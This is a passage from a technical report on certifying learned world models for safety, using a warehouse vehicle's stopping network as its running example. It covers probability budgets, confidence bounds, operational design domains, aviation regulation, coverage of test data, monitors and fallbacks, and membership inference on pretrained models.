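Total variation is too strict a measure for the vehicle's own guarantee. Suppose real and predicted stopping distances both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 5 cm, but the predicted mean is 2 cm off. The total variation distance is then 16%. To bring it down to 1 in 100,000, the predicted mean would have to be within about a thousandth of a millimetre of the real one.

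For safety, the model only needs to give, for each stop inside the region, a distance that the vehicle should not exceed, such as the predicted mean plus a margin. Shorter stops do no harm, so only a longer one counts as an *exceedance*. This fits with Dalrymple and colleagues, who ask that world models conservatively overestimate what can happen.

A collision during a shift then requires at least one of four events:

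- **Modelled harm.** The stated distance is longer than the gap to the barrier. The verifier calculates a 0.2% chance of this per shift.
- **An exceedance.** The real distance is longer than the stated one, at a stop inside the region.
- **A missed exit.** The vehicle leaves the region and the detector does not flag it. The vehicle leaves in 2% of shifts, and the detector misses 10% of those exits.
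- **A mishandled exit.** The detector flags the exit, but the fallback fails, which happens 1% of the time. To keep the sum simple, any flagged exit ends the vehicle's shift.

The probability of a collision is at most the sum of the four probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. The budget counts every missed exit as a collision because nobody has bounded what happens after a missed exit.

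The second probability comes from the 300,000 held-out stops, which included no exceedances. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent stops is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. Any higher rate would have produced at least one exceedance more than 95% of the time. The upper limit at 95% confidence is therefore 3/300,000, which is 0.001% per stop, or 0.1% per shift of 100 stops.

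| Part of the budget | Original figures | Half the exits missed | Only 20,000 held-out stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelled harm | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Exceedances | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Missed exits | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Mishandled exits | 0.018% | 0.01% | 0.018% |
| Total | 0.52% | 1.31% | 1.92% |

The original figures meet the specification of at most 1% per shift. If the detector misses half the exits, the vehicle fails the specification, even though its network is as accurate as before. It also fails if the developer has only 20,000 held-out stops, even with no exceedances among them, because that is too few to rule out a rate of 1.5% per shift. With the other figures unchanged, the developer needs about 52,000 stops without an exceedance.

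By the 3/n rule, if a car drives a million miles without needing a test driver to intervene, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below three per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues use this example but conclude, as is common, that the rate is probably below one in a million miles. That conclusion has only 63% confidence, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of producing the same record.

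One exceedance would not invalidate the vehicle's guarantee. The rule changes from 3/n to about 4.7/n for one exceedance and 17/n for ten. With ten among the 300,000 stops, the total would be 0.98%, which just passes. But the developer must fix the margin before looking at these stops. If the developer widened it until the exceedances disappeared and then counted zero on the same stops, the limit would be meaningless. The stops must also be close to independent.

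The exit, miss and mishandling rates also come from limited data, which makes the total less certain, so each rate needs its own upper limit. If the developer sets these three limits and the exceedance limit at 95% confidence each, the chance that all four hold could be as low as 80%. Raising each to 98.75% restores 95% confidence overall. The rule then becomes 4.4/n, and the exceedance part rises from 0.10% to 0.15%. The miss rate is probably the least reliable figure, since it comes from withheld parts of the data that may not resemble real exits.

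### What a new policy can break

The α in the first-exit bound holds at every point of the region, so the bound applies to any policy. The exceedance limit of 0.00001 is weaker, because it is an average over the conditions in the logs. A policy that spends more time where the model is inaccurate will have a higher exceedance rate, even if it never leaves the region.

The developer can bound the new policy's exceedance rate by comparing how often the old and new policies make each kind of stop. If no kind of stop is more than w times as common under the new policy as in the logs, the exceedance rate is at most w times the logged rate. With the original figures, the rate stays within budget for w up to 5.8. In the earlier example of a policy that takes wet corners faster, a strip with 30 of the 300,000 held-out stops came to account for 20 in every 100 stops, so w is 2,000 and the bound is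 useless.

*Survival Instinct* and most other theory in offline reinforcement learning assume that this ratio is finite for the best policy. A safety budget also requires that the ratio have a known, small value. If the ratio is large, the developer can restrict the policy, or run it cautiously and collect new held-out stops from those runs.

Changes outside the vehicle can have the same effect. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a self-driving car's safety record may stop being valid if people start driving more aggressively around such cars. A safety filter can also undermine its own calibration, because its interventions create situations absent from the recorded data. Cao and Bansal used recorded trajectories to set the maximum width of their filter's error range, and the resulting guarantee assumes that new trajectories are statistically interchangeable with the recorded ones.

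Their filter also adjusts the error range as it runs, using a method whose guarantee needs no such assumption. But that guarantee limits only the share of steps on which the error is larger than expected, and it takes time to become useful. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.05, the share could still be 25% after 100 steps. The guarantee also does not limit the probability of harm on any particular step.

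### Bounding harm over every plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a bound that does not require a known region. The system keeps many theories of how the world works and updates their probabilities as data arrive. Before each action, it finds the still-plausible theory that predicts the most harm, and refuses the action if the predicted harm is too high.

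A system can decide which theories are plausible by ranking them from most to least probable and keeping each one whose probability is at least c times the combined probability of itself and everything above it. If c is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays among the kept theories forever. The highest probability of harm that any kept theory predicts is then at least as high as the true probability. This holds even if the data are not independent and their distribution changes over time.

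Suppose the vehicle has two theories about wet floors. "Grip" says that friction stays constant, and has a prior probability of 95%. "Slide" says that the wheels slide in the missing corner, and has a prior probability of 5%. The theories make the same predictions everywhere else, so the 100,000 training stops do not change their probabilities. For a stop in the corner with the barrier 3.5 m away, "grip" gives a collision probability of 3 in 10 million, and "slide" gives nearly 100%.

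The average over both theories is 5%, which a system that tolerates a 10% risk would accept. The cautious bound is nearly 100%, provided c is low enough to keep "slide" on the list. The theories make different predictions where the data cannot show which is right, so the bound in effect marks the edge of the known region without anyone having to define it.

It could do so only because someone had thought to include "slide" among the theories. The proof assumes that the true theory is on the original list with a prior above zero. If "grip" were the only theory, the bound in the corner would be 3 in 10 million, but the vehicle would hit the barrier. The region-based guarantee avoids this assumption by treating everything outside K as a failure, whether or not anyone has a theory about it, but it requires someone to certify the error inside K.

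A long list of theories can make the system too cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a gambling machine with ten levers, which explodes if a reward is too high. There were 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally probable at first, so a 95% guarantee requires c to be below about 1 in 20,000. When c was close to zero, the system refused almost every action, which made it extremely safe but meant it earned very little. It rarely refused anything when c was close to 1, and the machine often exploded.

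They also proved a simpler bound for independent data, which uses the single theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. That bound holds only after enough data, and the proof does not give the amount. Other open problems include how to calculate the probabilities for realistic theories and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in a learned estimate of risk. For now, the method is most useful as a supplement. Engineers can list the ways they suspect a model might fail, and the vehicle can refuse any stop that would be dangerous if one of these still-plausible theories were true.

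### A true guarantee can still be useless

One objection is that a developer can make the guarantee as strong as they like by shrinking the region. If the vehicle's region contained only stops at 0.5 m/s on a dry floor, the network would hardly ever be wrong there, but the guarantee would cover almost none of the vehicle's work.

The budget partly addresses this, because a smaller region means more exits, so a tiny region would fail the specification instead of meeting it trivially. With the original figures, each exit has a 10.9% chance of counting as a collision, and modelled harm and exceedances already take up 0.3 percentage points of the 1% limit. The vehicle can therefore leave its region in at most 6.4% of shifts.

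That answer fails if the detector and the fallback are nearly perfect. A vehicle that always detects when it has left the known region, and always stops safely, could stay parked all the time and still meet the specification. A certificate should therefore state how often the vehicle leaves the region, along with the bound on harm.

Developers can also measure how much of the caution is unavoidable. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, studied filters that judge actions from a network's internal features. They grouped recorded actions with similar features into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. They proved that a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe actions to refuse every unsafe action in the data.

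Suppose the vehicle's floor camera cannot distinguish oil from water. Among 1,000 safe stops, 200 were on shiny wet floors, in the same cells as five dangerous stops on oil. The overlap is 20%, and no threshold would let the filter accept those 200 stops and reject the five. A sensor that detects oil could separate the two groups and bring the overlap close to zero, with no increase in risk.

Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of giving a filter information about safety in a visual navigation task, all set to the same limit on accepting unsafe actions. A separate network trained only on safety labels had the lowest overlap, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals. So better features can make a guarantee of the same strength much more useful.

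The measure depends on how finely the developer divides the cells. If every recorded action had its own cell, the overlap would be zero whatever the features. A filter that makes distinctions within a cell can also do better than the stated minimum. For the accompanying safety limit, the developer needs at least 99 recorded unsafe actions for calibration to limit the chance of accepting an unsafe action to 1%, and at least 999 to limit it to 0.1%. A warehouse with a good safety record may not have that many.

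The most direct reply to the objection is to enlarge the region by testing, which may take less data than the original region did. Suppose the vehicle would make one stop per shift in the missing corner if the guarantee allowed it. To keep that stop's share of the budget to 0.1%, the exceedance rate there must be at most 1 in 1,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 3,000 test stops with no exceedances, distributed across the corner as the vehicle's actual stops will be.

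## Certifying an operating domain and monitoring its boundary

Aviation regulators already approve machines only for stated conditions. An aircraft's *flight envelope* gives the combinations of altitude and speed at which its design has to work, and flying outside it is usually dangerous. Chemical regulators treat a model's applicability domain in much the same way. For machine learning, aviation has borrowed the car industry's term *operational design domain* (ODD) for the stated conditions under which a system or its learned part is designed to work.

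### One domain for the product, a smaller one for the network

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from the *operational domain*, which specifies all the foreseeable conditions in which the finished product must work. Engineers divide this domain among the product's parts, and each part's share is its operational design domain (ODD). The conditions fall into three groups: the environment (such as temperature, or blur in a camera image), the operation (such as altitude and speed) and the health of the system (such as whether it must cope with a failed sensor).

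Their example is a learned component used during takeoff, which consists of a network and the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The component has to work from Mach 0 to 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. But too few takeoffs below sea level have been recorded to train on, so the network's own domain starts at sea level.

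| | Aircraft | Warehouse vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Whole product | The full flight envelope | Any floor in the warehouse, at up to 3.0 m/s |
| Component containing the network | Takeoff, from −1,300 to 15,000 feet | Braking on any of those floors |
| Network | Takeoff, from 0 to 15,000 feet | The region that the training data fill |

The network's domain is normally smaller than the product's, so some other part of the product has to handle the difference. If an approval gives only the product's domain, a buyer would read that the vehicle can brake on any floor in the warehouse, without learning that the network has no data for floors wetter than 0.4.

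Conditions in use can also go beyond the specification. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. If nobody has excluded these aircraft, the component will operate at speeds up to Mach 0.5, which neither its specification nor its training data covers.

### Seven kinds of data

Kaakai and colleagues sort the data that a network may meet by their position relative to its domain. The vehicle examples are new.

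| Category | Aircraft example | Vehicle example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal: well inside the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet | 1.0 m/s, wetness 0.1 |
| Edge case: one condition at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level | 3.0 m/s, wetness 0.1 |
| Feasible corner case: limits meet, inside the domain | Mach 0.4 at sea level | 3.0 m/s, dry floor |
| Infeasible corner case: limits meet, outside the domain | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, higher than any runway | 3.0 m/s, wetness 0.4 |
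| Outlier: outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet | 2.8 m/s, wetness 0.35 |
| Inlier: an outlier that an error has moved inside | The same flight, recorded at 2,000 feet | Wetness 0.35 recorded as 0.035 |
| Novelty: inside only because the domain lacks a condition | Unusually warm air | Worn tyres |

"Infeasible" here means that the combination is not part of the intended function. No aircraft takes off at 15,000 feet, but the vehicle can easily reach 3.0 m/s on a floor with wetness 0.4, so its developer can't leave that combination out of the safety analysis.

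The last two categories are the most dangerous, because a monitor that checks the named conditions will accept both. In the novelty example, warm air lowers the aircraft's Mach number from 0.3 to 0.225, and the network responds as it would to an ordinary 0.225. The numbers are exaggerated, since air 30 °C warmer than usual lowers the Mach number at a given airspeed by only about 5%, but the logic holds. The monitor can't detect the missing condition, since the engineers would otherwise have included it in the domain. Kaakai and colleagues therefore rely mainly on careful development work to find the right conditions. For inliers, they suggest cross-checking independent inputs, such as two wetness sensors that do not share software.

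### What EASA asks for, and what is in force

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants evidence that an AI system works safely "within its declared operational domain" (EASA, 2026, a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators). In more detailed guidance, published in March 2024, EASA asks the applicant to define the learned component's operational design domain (ODD) and to show that the test data are *complete* and *representative*. Complete data cover every relevant combination of conditions in the ODD, and representative data follow the distribution prescribed for it. In the conference paper, EASA also suggests that regulators ask how, after approval, the operator will detect falling performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour.

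The same paper's rule of thumb is that an AI tool may need no qualification of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output for safety without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. A world model used to prove an aircraft system safe would usually need such qualification, because the proof relies on predictions that nobody checks one by one.

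Most of the framework is still in draft:

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Guidance on AI that assists people or cooperates with them | Published in March 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Published on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August |
| EASA's first proposed rules (NPA 2025-07) | General standards for AI that assists or cooperates | Published on 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026 |
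| EASA's second proposal | Applies those standards to each area of aviation | Not yet published on 10 September 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for developing and assuring systems with machine learning | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet answered the comments on its first proposal. EASA (2026) describes Proposed Issue 03 as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. Issue 03 is the first to cover systems that operate with no person present, so an aircraft equivalent of the driverless warehouse vehicle would fall outside the first proposed rules.

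EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation, and its American counterpart SAE are writing ED-324/ARP6983 together. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says aviation's existing software standards are insufficient because they assume that engineers write down what a program must do and then build it, whereas a network gets its behaviour from data. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a mature draft went out for comment in the summer of 2025 and EASA cited it in its proposed rules. The report gave the third quarter of 2026 as the expected publication date. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, later gave the end of that year, and lists a supplement on reinforcement learning for June 2027. Until ED-324/ARP6983 is published, an applicant has to agree with the regulator on what counts as enough evidence.

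### Covering a domain with many dimensions

EASA's guidance asks for complete coverage without saying how to measure it. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a method with five steps:

1. **Group** conditions that describe nearly the same thing, such as the type and the intensity of rain.
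2. **Find dependencies** between the remaining conditions, and separate those that follow from physics from those that can only be estimated from data.
3. **Remove combinations** that are impossible or harmless.
4. **Divide each condition into bins**, with narrower bins where small differences matter more.
5. **Check every remaining combination of bins.** A combination counts as covered if at least one recorded test falls in it. The empty ones become a list of new tests to run.

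They tried it on VerticalCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its advice depends on the difference in altitude (100 bins), the two aircraft's vertical speeds (32 bins each), the seconds until the aircraft are closest (60 bins) and the previous advice (nine values).

| Stage | Combinations |
|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 |
| After merging all previous advice and assuming that the other aircraft flies level | 192,000 |
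| After removing encounters judged unable to become dangerous | 76,416 |
| Covered by 1.97 million recorded states | 2,001 |

The final coverage is 2.6%. The recordings came from earlier simulations that nobody had designed for coverage, so the low figure is not a criticism of VerticalCAS. The useful result is the list of 74,415 missing combinations.

One of the two rules for removing encounters follows from simple physics. A near-collision means a vertical gap of less than 100 feet, and the aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet a minute, or about 53 feet a second. With τ seconds left, only altitude differences up to

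100 + 53τ feet

can still become dangerous. At 10 seconds that is about 630 feet, and beyond about 26 seconds the whole range of 1,500 feet matters. As long as the other aircraft does fly level, no advice from the network could cause a near-collision from outside this limit in the time left.

The second rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Stefani and colleagues call these encounters non-critical and say that the method discards no safety-relevant combination. That is doubtful, because a faulty network could issue a descend command to an aircraft that is above the other one and climbing, and tests restricted to converging aircraft would never reveal this fault.

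The largest reduction comes from merging the values of the previous advice and fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed, which cuts the number of combinations by a factor of 288, compared with 2.5 for the two rules together. The previous advice is one of the system's inputs and has nine possible values, yet a combination counts as covered after a test with any one of them. Anyone judging such a coverage figure should therefore ask how many combinations the developer started with and why the developer made each reduction.

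Coverage looks much higher when each condition is checked separately. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, using recordings from the same series of simulations. The data covered every bin for time, 90% of the bins for altitude and 64% of the bins for the aircraft's own vertical speed. When the conditions were combined, using the earlier paper's slightly different bins, the data covered about 3% of the 192,000 combinations.

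In its guidance, EASA anticipates a check on pairs of conditions, which would reveal the combination missing from the vehicle's data. The check could still miss an absent combination of three conditions. If the vehicle also carried loads, its data might include fast stops on wet floors, fast stops with heavy loads, and heavy loads on wet floors, but no fast stops with heavy loads on wet floors.

Data can also reach nearly every bin and still be badly distributed. In the second paper, the altitude differences were mostly within 500 feet, although the domain extended to 2,800 feet either way. To measure the mismatch, the researchers compared the share of data in each bin, Q, with the share it should have, P:

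D = Σ P · log(P / Q)

D is zero for a perfect match, and the researchers treat 0.5 or more as a failure. If half of the vehicle's stops should be on damp floors but only 10% of the recorded ones are, D is 0.51. For the altitude data it was 1.04. On a second measure, Cramér's V, the same data scored 0.17, which counts as "good". By the paper's formulas, a V that low would keep D below about 0.3, so at least one figure was probably calculated differently. The target was also an assumption, a bell curve chosen by expert judgement. The data's concentration near zero is clear without either score, but the researchers chose the pass marks themselves, and EASA has not set any.

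### What the named conditions leave out

A combination counts as covered after a single test, which proves very little. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. Bounding the rate at 1 in 1,000 in each of the 76,416 combinations would take about 3,000 independent tests per combination, or 229 million in total. That many tests may be possible in a fast simulator, but not with real aircraft.

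Stefani and colleagues acknowledge a deeper problem, which is that the method covers the conditions engineers have named, while the network responds to its own internal features. Two equally wet floors might produce very different features in a network that works from camera images if one is painted and reflects the lights. Different inputs can also produce similar features, as they did in the earlier classifier that could not tell dogs from cats.

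A developer can test for missing conditions by looking for patterns in the errors inside a single bin. Suppose a camera-based version of the vehicle's network has 3,000 held-out stops in one bin, and the vehicle exceeds the stated stopping distance in three of them, a rate of 0.1%. If all three were among the 100 stops on painted floors, the rate there is 3%. All three would fall in that group by chance only about once in 28,000 times, so the finding would be convincing even if the developer had tried 100 ways of splitting the data. Paint then belongs in the ODD, and the vehicle needs a way to recognise it.

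This works only for differences that somebody recorded. It helps to log data the network doesn't use, such as the location, the camera's serial number and the date of the last tyre change. The developer can also group the images by their internal features and look for groups that are common in operation but rare in the test data. Neither step proves that the list of conditions is complete.

### Watching the boundary

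In use, the simplest monitor compares measured conditions, such as an aircraft's altitude, the brightness of a camera image or the wetness of a floor, with the limits in the approval. An engineer can read and test such a rule. A detector on the raw input can help catch problems that nobody named, such as a fogged lens, but with the misses and false alarms described earlier. A third kind of monitor checks the output and can catch a novel input if it pushes the network's answer outside a plausible range. Kaakai and colleagues list several ways for a system to respond, such as replacing a bad input or handing over to another controller, but test none of them.

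Even a rule on a named condition needs a margin for sensor error. The vehicle's wetness sensor has a standard error of 0.05, so on a floor of wetness 0.32 it will read below the 0.30 limit about a third of the time. To flag a floor just above the limit in 95% of cases, the monitor has to act on any reading above about 0.22, so the vehicle will slow down on many floors it could have crossed at full speed.

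The monitor also needs time to respond. The vehicle can enter the missing corner by rolling at 3.0 m/s from a damp patch onto a wetter one, and a sensor under the vehicle would detect the change only once the vehicle was on the wetter patch. Suppose instead that a sensor measures the ground ahead, the system needs 0.2 seconds to react, and the vehicle slows by 1.25 m/s every second, roughly as in the earlier examples.

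| Floor ahead | Required action | Distance needed from 3.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Wetness 0.3 to 0.4 | Slow to 2.5 m/s before reaching it | 1.7 m |
| Wetness above 0.4 | Stop before reaching it | 4.2 m |

The distance in the first row is 0.6 m of travel during the reaction plus 1.1 m of braking. A sensor with a 2 m forward range would be enough for the corner but not for standing water.

The *fallback* takes over when the monitor raises a flag, so its own domain has to include every state in which the handover can happen. Braking hard after entering the corner does not meet this requirement, because it relies on friction that nobody has measured. A safer design never exceeds 2.5 m/s unless the sensor has confirmed that the floor ahead is dry enough. The vehicle's top speed is then 17% lower where the sensor can't see, but it cannot enter the corner by mistake. It still has to stop in time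 for standing water.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so control has to pass to a conventional system or to a pilot, who needs time to understand the situation. EASA warns in its conference paper that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and wants regulators to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. For systems that fly with no person present, the fallback has to be automatic.

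Tests should measure the monitor and the fallback together, because a monitor's detection rate alone does not show whether the fallback can act in time. In the earlier fusion example, the fallback may have to act within a tenth of a second. Seo and colleagues tested the two together on their Jenga robot and measured a large benefit, but a robot arm can stop and wait for help, which most vehicles in traffic cannot do.

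### Watching the approval itself

Operators also have to check that the assumptions behind the approval still hold. The probability budget assumed that the vehicle leaves its known region in 2% of shifts, and the budget fails once that figure passes 6.4%. At the assumed rate, a detector that catches 90% of exits should flag about 1.8 per 100 shifts. If staff investigate whenever it flags five or more in 100 shifts, they will do so needlessly in about 4% of 100-shift periods while the rate stays at 2%. They will notice a rise to 6.4% within the first 100 shifts about 70% of the time.

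The number of flags can fall because the detector is failing, so staff should regularly test it with inputs known to be outside the region. They should also review the flagged cases, as Kaakai and colleagues recommend, because some may show that the original domain was too narrow for the job.

A regulator can withdraw part of an approval when the assumptions behind it fail. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, Fortune reported that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted, and paused driverless freeway rides throughout the United States. A week later, its cars were still running on city streets, giving more than half a million rides a week.

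The restriction was based on road type, which is easy to state and enforce. But conditions on a road can change overnight. An ODD that lists "freeways" should also specify whether it includes closures, temporary lanes and police directing traffic, and what the car must do when it encounters a condition the ODD does not cover.

### Questions for someone judging a domain-limited approval

1. What is the domain of the whole product, what is the domain of its learned part, and what handles the conditions in between?
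2. Which conditions did the developer consider and leave out, and what evidence shows that they don't matter?
3. How many combinations of conditions did the developer remove before calculating coverage? Could a faulty network make any of the removed ones dangerous?
4. How many independent tests support the stated error rate in the least-tested part of the domain?
5. Do the errors inside any one bin cluster around something that the domain doesn't name?
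6. How far ahead can the monitor see a boundary, after allowing for sensor error and reaction time, and is that far enough for the fallback to finish?
7. Has anyone tested the fallback from the states in which it will really take over, including states outside the network's domain?
8. How often does the product leave the domain in use, who reviews those cases, and at what number does the approval lapse?
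9. Which changes, such as new tyres, a retrained network or a different driving policy, require new evidence before the product can operate again?

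## Using pretrained models whose training data are unknown

The vehicle's developer can state the domain of `stopping_net` because the same team recorded the stops it was trained on. A *pretrained model* is a network that somebody else has trained on a very large collection of text, images or video. Developers who adapt one to their own tasks usually can't find out what that collection covered.

Not knowing the training data undermines most of the earlier methods, which start from that data. The withheld-corner test even becomes misleading. The developer can leave fast, wet stops out of the data used to adapt a video model, but the model's pretraining data may include similar videos. A good score on the withheld stops could then result from pretraining, so it would not show how the model performs in conditions absent from all its training data.

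### Four ways to use a pretrained model

A video model could replace `stopping_net` as a **likelihood**. It would take the first frames of a stop and give probabilities for the frames that follow. An inference algorithm can still exploit the model's errors, but the developer can no longer confine the search to a region around the training data.

A language model could supply a **prior** by reading the maintenance log and estimating how likely an aisle is to be wet at 3 a.m. Even if that prior is bad, a good observation can make it almost harmless. If the spare wetness sensor from the earlier example reads "dry", the posterior probability that the floor's wetness is 0.35 is at most about 0.1% for any prior from 0 to 0.5. Without the sensor, the verifier has to work with the whole range from 0 to 0.5.

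An image network used as a **feature extractor** turns each picture of the floor into a few hundred numbers, and a small network trained on the vehicle's own stops makes the prediction from them. The developer knows the small network's training data and can draw a region around them in feature space. The danger is that the features may leave out something that affects stopping. Staff can photograph pairs of floors with different grip and check that the features differ, but they can only check the differences they think of.

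As the **author of a probabilistic program**, a language model produces code that people can read. It might write:

```
grip     = 0.139 - 0.028 * wetness
distance = speed**2 / (2 * grip * 9.81)
```

An engineer reading the program can quickly see that it treats grip as independent of speed, and so leaves out sliding wheels. In the missing corner it gives the same wrong 3.1 m as the earlier ensemble. The engineer can also ask where 0.139 came from and replace it with a measurement. Once somebody has checked the code, the language model's training data no longer matter, because only the code runs. That advantage disappears if the program calls another unexamined network, and reviewers can miss mistakes in a long program.

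Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A trained black-box simulator, such as the video model, is at Level 1, and a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models is at Level 2. People can test the generator by checking whether it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature. Level 3 requires experts to audit the causal models fully, and Level 4 requires a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws. Programs written by language models can reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on the audit, though making them accurate is a major challenge. One system can mix levels, so the vehicle could use audited code for braking and a weaker model for how people move around the warehouse.

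### What model providers disclose

Providers of general-purpose AI models in the European Union must publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). This requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market before it took effect. The AI Office has been able to enforce the requirement since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

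The form covers all stages of training. Providers use it to report the month of their latest data, the large public data sets they used, and the top 10% of crawled internet domains by amount of content. They don't have to list individual works or give the exact mix of sources. They report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, and the middle box runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The vehicle's developer might learn from the form that a model was trained on over a million hours of video, but not whether any of it showed a vehicle braking on a soaked floor. The Commission designed the form mainly to help copyright holders and others use their legal rights, so the missing detail doesn't mean the form fails at its purpose.

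Many summaries contain less than the form requires. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group, reviewed 38 of them in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most providers named Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, without giving the version, and none listed the websites they had crawled. By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to lack a required one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, received an A and an A+.

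### A model whose data anyone can search

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases its OLMo language models with their training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer from OLMo 2 with all 3.2 billion of the model's training documents, about 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool keeps a sorted index of every position in the text, so it can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes about 42 steps. It shows documents that share long or rare phrases with the answer. Tracing a typical answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

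The tool finds only exact matches. Liu and colleagues also warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. When an Olmo model gave wrong facts about the software developer Simon Willison, none of the documents the tool highlighted looked relevant to him. Exact matching also fails when someone changes the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source first.

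Open data also let researchers study what causes a model's behaviour. In September 2026 Ai2 reported that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of networks, had traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested fixes. But full access to the training data still would not give the vehicle's developer an error bound. Even if a search found thousands of documents about sliding wheels, the model could predict the wrong stopping distance at 2.8 m/s.

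### Testing whether a text was in the data

*Membership inference* methods use a model's behaviour to estimate whether a particular text was in its training data. A network tends to give texts it was trained on a slightly higher probability, so a test can compare a score based on that probability with a threshold.

Older benchmarks made it look easier than it is to tell whether a model was trained on a given text. Some used Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as the training texts and pages from after 2023 as the texts the model hadn't seen, so a test could succeed by recognising newer subjects. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) removed this shortcut by matching the two groups on word frequencies and, where possible, on date and quality. After matching, a classifier that used only the words, without the model, had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing. The best of 18 membership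 tests reached 0.68. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the groups, the scores of some tests moved by up to 0.42.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B and inserted one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. Ai2's original run served as the control, since it used the same data in the same order except for the insertions.

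Their main analysis covered 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with each inserted document appearing once. Tests that used only the finished model had AUROCs within 0.07 of chance. Comparison with the control, which outsiders do not have for commercial models, raised the AUROC to 0.767, but a threshold with 1% false alarms still caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents. A more refined score with a separate threshold for each type of source caught 31.4%.

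Evidence about a whole collection is much stronger. With the control, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, compared with 87 pairs when the reference was an earlier published version of the model. This could help someone show that a model had trained on a particular archive of crash reports, if they also had similar reports that were certainly not in the training data.

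However, membership is a poor guide to coverage. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a paraphrase may carry the same information as a training text without counting as a member. In an experiment by Banaei and colleagues, inserting a scientific paper into the training data raised the probability of its tokens by about 2.3% more than for its matched partner. But papers that were never inserted also gained about 4.3%, because the model had trained on similar papers. A perfect membership test would label those papers as outside the data, although training had changed how the model handled them.

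### Later events and invented worlds

Events that happened after training ended cannot have been in the training data, so the vehicle's developer can download a model, record new stops afterwards and test the model on them. The model cannot have memorised these stops, but a new stop at 1.0 m/s on a dry floor is still a familiar kind of event. The earlier tests on record-breaking weather were more demanding because the events had to be both later and more extreme than those in the training data.

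The date of the latest training data can be unclear. AIAL criticised summaries for wording such as "some data was collected up to" a given date, which leaves open when the rest was collected. A hosted model may also look up recent events online. Counting only events that happened after the developer saved a copy of the model, and running that copy offline, avoids both problems.

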